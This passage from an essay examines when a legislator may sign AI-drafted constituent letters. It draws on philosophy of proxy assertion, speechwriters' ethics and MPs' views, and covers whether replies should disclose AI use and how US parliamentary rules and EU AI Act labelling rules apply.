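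Under the new Spec, GPT may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, while leaving the decision to the user. Similarly, the model could tell the aide that the tenant will probably read "Tenants will be on my mind" as a promise, then write the sentence if he still wants it.

None of this would stop a representative who wants to give people opposite impressions. Outsiders could detect this as Grose and colleagues did, using matched letters from real constituents on both sides of an issue. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment since offices began drafting with AI. Comparing offices that use AI heavily with offices that don't would be a good way to find out whether easier drafting has made tailoring more common.

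## When may a representative sign words that an AI wrote?

A letter can be accurate and fair to its recipient even if the representative has never seen it. Whether she may sign it depends on how someone else's words come to count as hers. This can happen when she authorises someone in advance to write for her, approves the finished text, or finds out later what was sent and stands by it.

In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig discusses a 2017 statement by Barack Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, denying that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Ludwig calls this proxy assertion because the principal (Obama) asserted something through a proxy (Lewis). The denial committed Obama as if he had made it himself, even if he was asleep at the time, because he had authorised Lewis to speak for him and the audience understood the arrangement. A proxy isn't lying when he passes on a message he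 privately disbelieves, and if the message is a lie, the principal is the one who lied.

Many spokespeople choose their own words, which Ludwig compares to ghostwriting. The gist of what they say then binds the principal, but he may disown details he never had in mind and anything outside the spokesperson's authority. He may also adopt such remarks afterwards, and his silence often counts as acceptance if he knows about them and has had a chance to object.

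A representative can less easily disown the details of a letter she has signed. If Lewis had said "I", he would have meant himself, so listeners could distinguish between the two men. In a letter, "I" means the representative, whoever typed it, and the constituent can't tell the message she intended from an aide's phrasing.

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, is stricter than Ludwig about mistakes. She writes mainly about organisations, but thinks much the same holds for a person who hires a sloppy lawyer. In one of her examples, a tobacco company authorises a spokesman to discuss the safety of smoking. Because he wasn't listening at board meetings, he wrongly announces that the company accepts that smoking causes emphysema. Lackey calls him a bad spokesman, but the company has still made the statement and has to retract it. If he instead announces the company's favourite film, he has gone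 rogue, because his authority doesn't cover films, and the company can disown the remark.

Suppose an aide may describe the representative's votes but may not make promises. He tells the tenant that she opposed any exemption for small landlords, which clearly contradicts what she told him to convey. Ludwig would let her disown the statement for that reason, while Lackey would treat it as hers and require her to take it back. Lackey's answer suits correspondence better because the tenant couldn't see the aide's instructions. If the aide instead promises that she will back an extension, both would let her disown the promise. The tenant couldn't see that limit on the aide's authority either, so she owes the tenant a prompt correction.

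### Does an AI draft meet the same conditions?

| How the reply came about | What makes it the representative's |
|---|---|
| She approved a form letter | Her approval of the text |
| An aide wrote it and she didn't read it | The authority she gave the aide |
| AI drafted it, and an aide read it and sent it | The aide's authority, since he has adopted the words |
| AI drafted it and nobody read it | Only her decision to use the system |

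The difference between the last two rows matters most. On Lackey's account, a group asserts something through a spokesperson only if the spokesperson intends to convey it. She imagines an automated system that combines entries from three committee members and publishes a conclusion that none of them knew about. Strictly speaking, the committee hasn't asserted the conclusion, because nobody intended to convey it. An AI draft sent unread is in much the same position. If an aide reads the draft and decides to send it, someone does intend to convey what it says.

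Human review therefore catches errors and also ensures that someone can vouch for each sentence. An aide who clicks "approve" on 50 drafts without opening them can't vouch for any of them, even if all 50 happen to be right.

When a representative signs a letter without reading it, her signature makes her answerable for the text but doesn't show that she agrees with it, whether an aide or a chatbot wrote it. People are generally bound by contracts they sign unread, and a constituent can fairly hold her to a promise in the letter.

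A representative's later acceptance can't authorize most letters she hasn't read, because her silence counts as acceptance only if she knows what was sent, and with 500 replies a week she won't. Lackey describes a protester who keeps speaking to the media for her group and gradually gains the authority to do so because nobody objects. A correspondent who has answered housing letters for years may have gained authority in the same way, if the representative has seen enough of the letters to object. A drafting system can't gain authority this way if she never looks at its output.

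Some philosophers treat the machine itself as the proxy. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Green and Michel, who hold that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. That would be a strange way to read a representative's letter to a tenant about rents, since the tenant wants to hold the representative, not a software company, to what the letter says.

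Löhr accepts the proxy view for a voice assistant that places an order with Amazon, but not for a chatbot that keeps learning from its user. The company can't predict or control what such a chatbot will tell a particular person. If the chatbot breaks a promise, the user may have nobody they can properly blame, which Löhr calls a "speech act responsibility gap".

The responsibility gap is much smaller for a representative's office, because the representative chose to send the text in her name and could have had someone read it first. If she can't predict what promises a system will write, that is a good reason not to let it write any, and it hardly excuses her for those it does write. It is less clear how much blame the aide or the supplier should share. Garcia-Godinez notes in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) that philosophers have done little work on when principals and proxies are responsible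 for what they do together.

### What speechwriters think makes ghostwriting honest

People disputed the ethics of ghostwriting long before AI. In 1961 Ernest Bormann argued that it deceives audiences much as plagiarism does, because a ghostwritten speech doesn't represent the speaker's own ability. In *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024) put this charge to 20 speechwriters, most of them working for governments. Most rejected it, and one called it "ridiculous". They regard a speech as the speaker's own if the speaker has worked on it with them and fully endorses it. Some saw an ethical problem when the speaker and writer hardly collaborate, or when a lobbyist has written the speech.

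The respondents came from professional conferences and have an interest in defending their trade, so the survey is better evidence of the standards speechwriters set themselves than of how often they meet them.

Ordinary political mail often has difficulty meeting those standards. A writer for a Swedish prime minister described learning what to write through "hours and hours of dialogue", but a junior aide who answers letters about the rent cap may never have discussed it with the representative. Even in the White House, speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often had weak links to the president and to policy discussions, according to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites. If honest ghostwriting requires close collaboration, a lot of human ghostwriting falls short. An AI draft based on the representative's own notes, which she then reworks, would meet the standard more easily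 than a letter by an intern she has never met.

Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* (2009) quotes the media blogger Dan Kennedy, who held candidates' newspaper articles to a higher standard than their speeches. He reasoned that candidates have to say their speeches aloud but might never see the articles published under their names. A representative might likewise never see a letter sent to a constituent under his or her name.

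### What the politicians disagree about

Labour MP Mike Reader had to defend his use of ChatGPT after a train passenger photographed him using it to refine a reply to a constituent. In *I use AI as an MP*, a piece for the Westminster magazine The House, he argues that MPs should use such tools as long as "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". His office has given its tool his policies, priorities and "red lines", and someone checks, edits and personalises every reply.

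Reader's rule fits the idea that words don't count as anyone's until a person adopts them. The rule requires only "a human", not "the MP", so a caseworker could approve a letter that Reader never sees. But on the train Reader did the checking himself, and few representatives read a caseworker's reply that closely.

In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs*, the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty says that relying on ChatGPT to answer constituents "makes a mockery of the role MPs play". Better checking wouldn't meet this objection, because he thinks that answering constituents is part of the job. MPs already leave much of that work to their staff, but Obese-Jecty also compares AI casework to using an overseas call centre. Call centres employ people, so his complaint may be less about machines than about handing constituents to someone outside the office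 who doesn't know the place or answer to the MP. That complaint largely wouldn't apply to an aide who uses AI to tidy a letter about a case he has worked on for months.

The Labour MP Charlotte Nichols avoids AI in her work. She worries about where sensitive information would go, and thinks that having staff check everything an AI produces "sounds like more work, not less". Fu and colleagues' volunteers saved time, but they had no legislator's record to check the drafts against. Nichols could well be right that AI would add work when letters need that check.

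Nichols sees more value in AI for press releases and social media posts, partly because she employs no communications staff. A misstated position in a press release can reach many more people than one in a letter, but a press release is one short text that an MP can easily read before it goes out. She would rather have an honest conversation with the public about how much mail such small teams can handle.

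Luke Evans, the Conservative in Parliament's Copilot pilot, gave the first AI-written speech there in 2022. He is happy for MPs to use AI to summarise a briefing but would worry if anyone used it to "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer". Most people would probably agree, but the rule is hard to follow. If a representative hasn't formed an opinion on extending the rent cap, an aide who asks an AI to write a reply about it has outsourced that opinion, perhaps without noticing.

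The Canadian Liberal MP Greg Fergus, who calls himself "an analog man", doesn't find AI useful for "actually creatively engaging" in a place where members discuss laws and represent people (Wilson, 2026, *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?*). His colleague Ben Carr would let AI organise his ideas but finds it "somewhat problematic" to have it write a whole speech. Luc Berthold, a Conservative from Quebec, uses AI for research but complains that it has none of Quebecers' emotion.

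These Canadian objections are mainly about speaking in Parliament. Someone could share them and still accept AI for routine mail, roughly as Davey proposes. She points out that human attention in an MP's office is limited. Parliament could pay for more staff, but staffing budgets have already risen by over 68% since 2018 and voters dislike paying more. MPs could tell people to expect slower replies, but when Davey's office set a longer deadline for campaign emails, constituents often complained that it was too long. The remaining option is AI, and Davey argues that if the public doesn't want MPs to use it for speeches, it should let them use it elsewhere, such as to answer mass email campaigns.

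The bargain makes sense as a way to ration attention, since a person who clicked a button to send a campaign's text has less claim on an MP's time than someone facing eviction. But most of the extra risk to fidelity comes from having AI word each reply differently, which campaign mail seldom needs. An office could avoid that risk by having AI recognise the campaign, attach the approved letter and pick out the few people who added a question of their own. This would save many of the hours Davey wants to save without a model writing anything about the MP's views. The office would still have to choose to spend those hours on people who need them.

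### Should the letter mention AI?

The case for disclosure is that readers draw conclusions from who wrote a reply. A constituent who thinks his representative spent ten minutes on a reply will infer that she considered his problem. If a model wrote it in seconds and an aide glanced at it, he is wrong about something he may care about, even if every sentence is true. If he knew that AI had drafted the reply, he might also ask the office to confirm any promise in it before relying on it.

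First Things' *Ghostwriter Town* makes a similar case against human ghostwriters. Its example is an elderly woman in Des Moines who reads an article under her congressman's name and believes he wrote it. Defenders of the practice reply that everybody knows about ghostwriters. *Ghostwriter Town* argues that if this were true, printing the staff member's name next to the congressman's would do no harm, yet nobody does it.

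Staff authorship is also the main argument against AI labels. Offices rarely disclose that an aide wrote a letter, though this can mislead the reader about the representative's attention as much as undisclosed AI use can. If only AI-assisted letters carry a notice, people may assume that the representative wrote the others herself. Disclosure also tends to reduce trust in the sender, so a rule that relied on offices to disclose AI use voluntarily would penalise the honest ones. Świątczak-Wasilewska quotes Tarver, a writer on the subject, who thought that thanking the speechwriter at the end would spoil most speeches.

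The comparison with aides doesn't settle the matter, because one could equally conclude that offices should disclose both kinds of help. The two also differ in how well they meet Ludwig's requirement that the audience understand the arrangement. Lackey objects to this requirement. If a police chief appoints a woman as spokesperson in a town so sexist that it ignores her, Lackey thinks she still speaks for the police because she has the authority. Ludwig replies that it is enough for the wider community to sustain the practice, even if some people reject it.

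Letters written by staff have long had that kind of general acceptance, despite the woman in Des Moines, but AI letters don't have it yet. Wilson reports that in polling for *The Economist*, British voters "strenuously disapprove" of politicians using AI to write. On Lackey's view, an AI-assisted letter that an authorised aide sends is still the representative's statement whether or not voters approve. But it can give them a false idea of how she produced it, which is a good reason to tell them AI was used while the practice is new.

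A standing notice would meet most of the concerns on both sides. The office could say on its website and in its automatic acknowledgements that aides and AI help draft replies, and explain who checks them and how to reach a person. This would avoid singling out AI or attaching a warning to each letter. A reply that nobody in the office has read should carry its own notice, because the recipient would otherwise assume that someone had read it. The office should also cut sentences that claim attention the representative never gave. "I read your letter with great care" is false if she didn't read it, whether an aide or a model wrote the line.

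### Which rules applied in late 2026?

Most parliaments started with no rules of their own. Williamson, in *AI in parliaments*, cites a 2024 report by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of parliaments, in which only 14% had internal regulations on AI. The share is probably higher now. The main rules and guidelines that bear on a representative's letters differ in what they cover:

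| Rules | Date | What they require | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House policy | September 2024 | A manager approves the use of AI for constituent letters and talking points | Staff who break the rules risk discipline; the member answers to voters |
| US Senate memo | March 2026 | Staff may use three named chatbots for official work | The senator answers to voters |
| IPU guidelines | 2024 | Nothing binding; they advise parliaments | Whoever each parliament decides |
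| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Notices and labels for some AI systems and text | The office or the supplier, but only for a missing notice, label or mark |

The House manager decides whether to use AI, so a manager could approve the practice and leave an intern to check the drafts. The Senate memo, as news reports describe it, doesn't require the senator to read the drafts either.

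At Westminster, the MPs who spoke to PoliticsHome described their own habits and cited no parliamentary rule about who must read an AI draft. Reader chose his own safeguards. Nichols worries about the GDPR, the data protection law, which limits what an office may do with constituents' personal information but has little to do with whether a letter gives the MP's views. An MP whose AI-drafted letter is wrong therefore answers for it to the constituent and at the next election, much as they would for an aide's mistake.

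Williamson argues that people should always review AI recommendations and that MPs should stay fully accountable for decisions made with AI's help. Staff can do the review, but the MP can't pass the blame to them or to the software. Besides the IPU, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which supports parliaments abroad, published guidelines in 2024. Neither body can discipline an MP who ignores its advice.

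The EU's rules have more legal force but a narrower scope. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that Article 50 requires openness about AI but doesn't restrict what people use it for. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure users know when they are dealing with one, so an AI Mark in the EU would need something like the greeting Sewards's callers heard.

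Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU granted this extension in an amending regulation published on 24 July, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

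Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty could apply to a representative's office. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the official guidelines include politics among these matters. A newsletter or an article on the representative's website seems to qualify. A private reply to one tenant probably doesn't, since the office hasn't published it. A standard reply sent to thousands of people is harder to classify.

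The label isn't necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) covers this exception in a separate section of the guidelines it issued on 20 July. Stephenson Harwood explains that the review has to be substantive, so a quick glance isn't enough. The Commission also allows an exception for standard editing, which includes correcting spelling and grammar. Companies and other organisations can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

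Under the exception, review by a responsible human can replace a label. Lackey's account supports a similar conclusion, since a person who has really reviewed a text can mean what it states. But the public sees no label in either case, so it can't tell an office that reviews its newsletters properly from one that only claims to. People edit AI drafts lightly, so some offices will probably rely on the exception without properly reviewing what they sign.

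According to Stephenson Harwood, the exemption also ends if an AI makes material changes after sign-off. If a representative approves a newsletter about the rent cap and a model then rewrites it once for tenants and once for landlords, her approval covers neither version. The office has to review both versions or label them, and even a correct label wouldn't excuse a promise that the model added.
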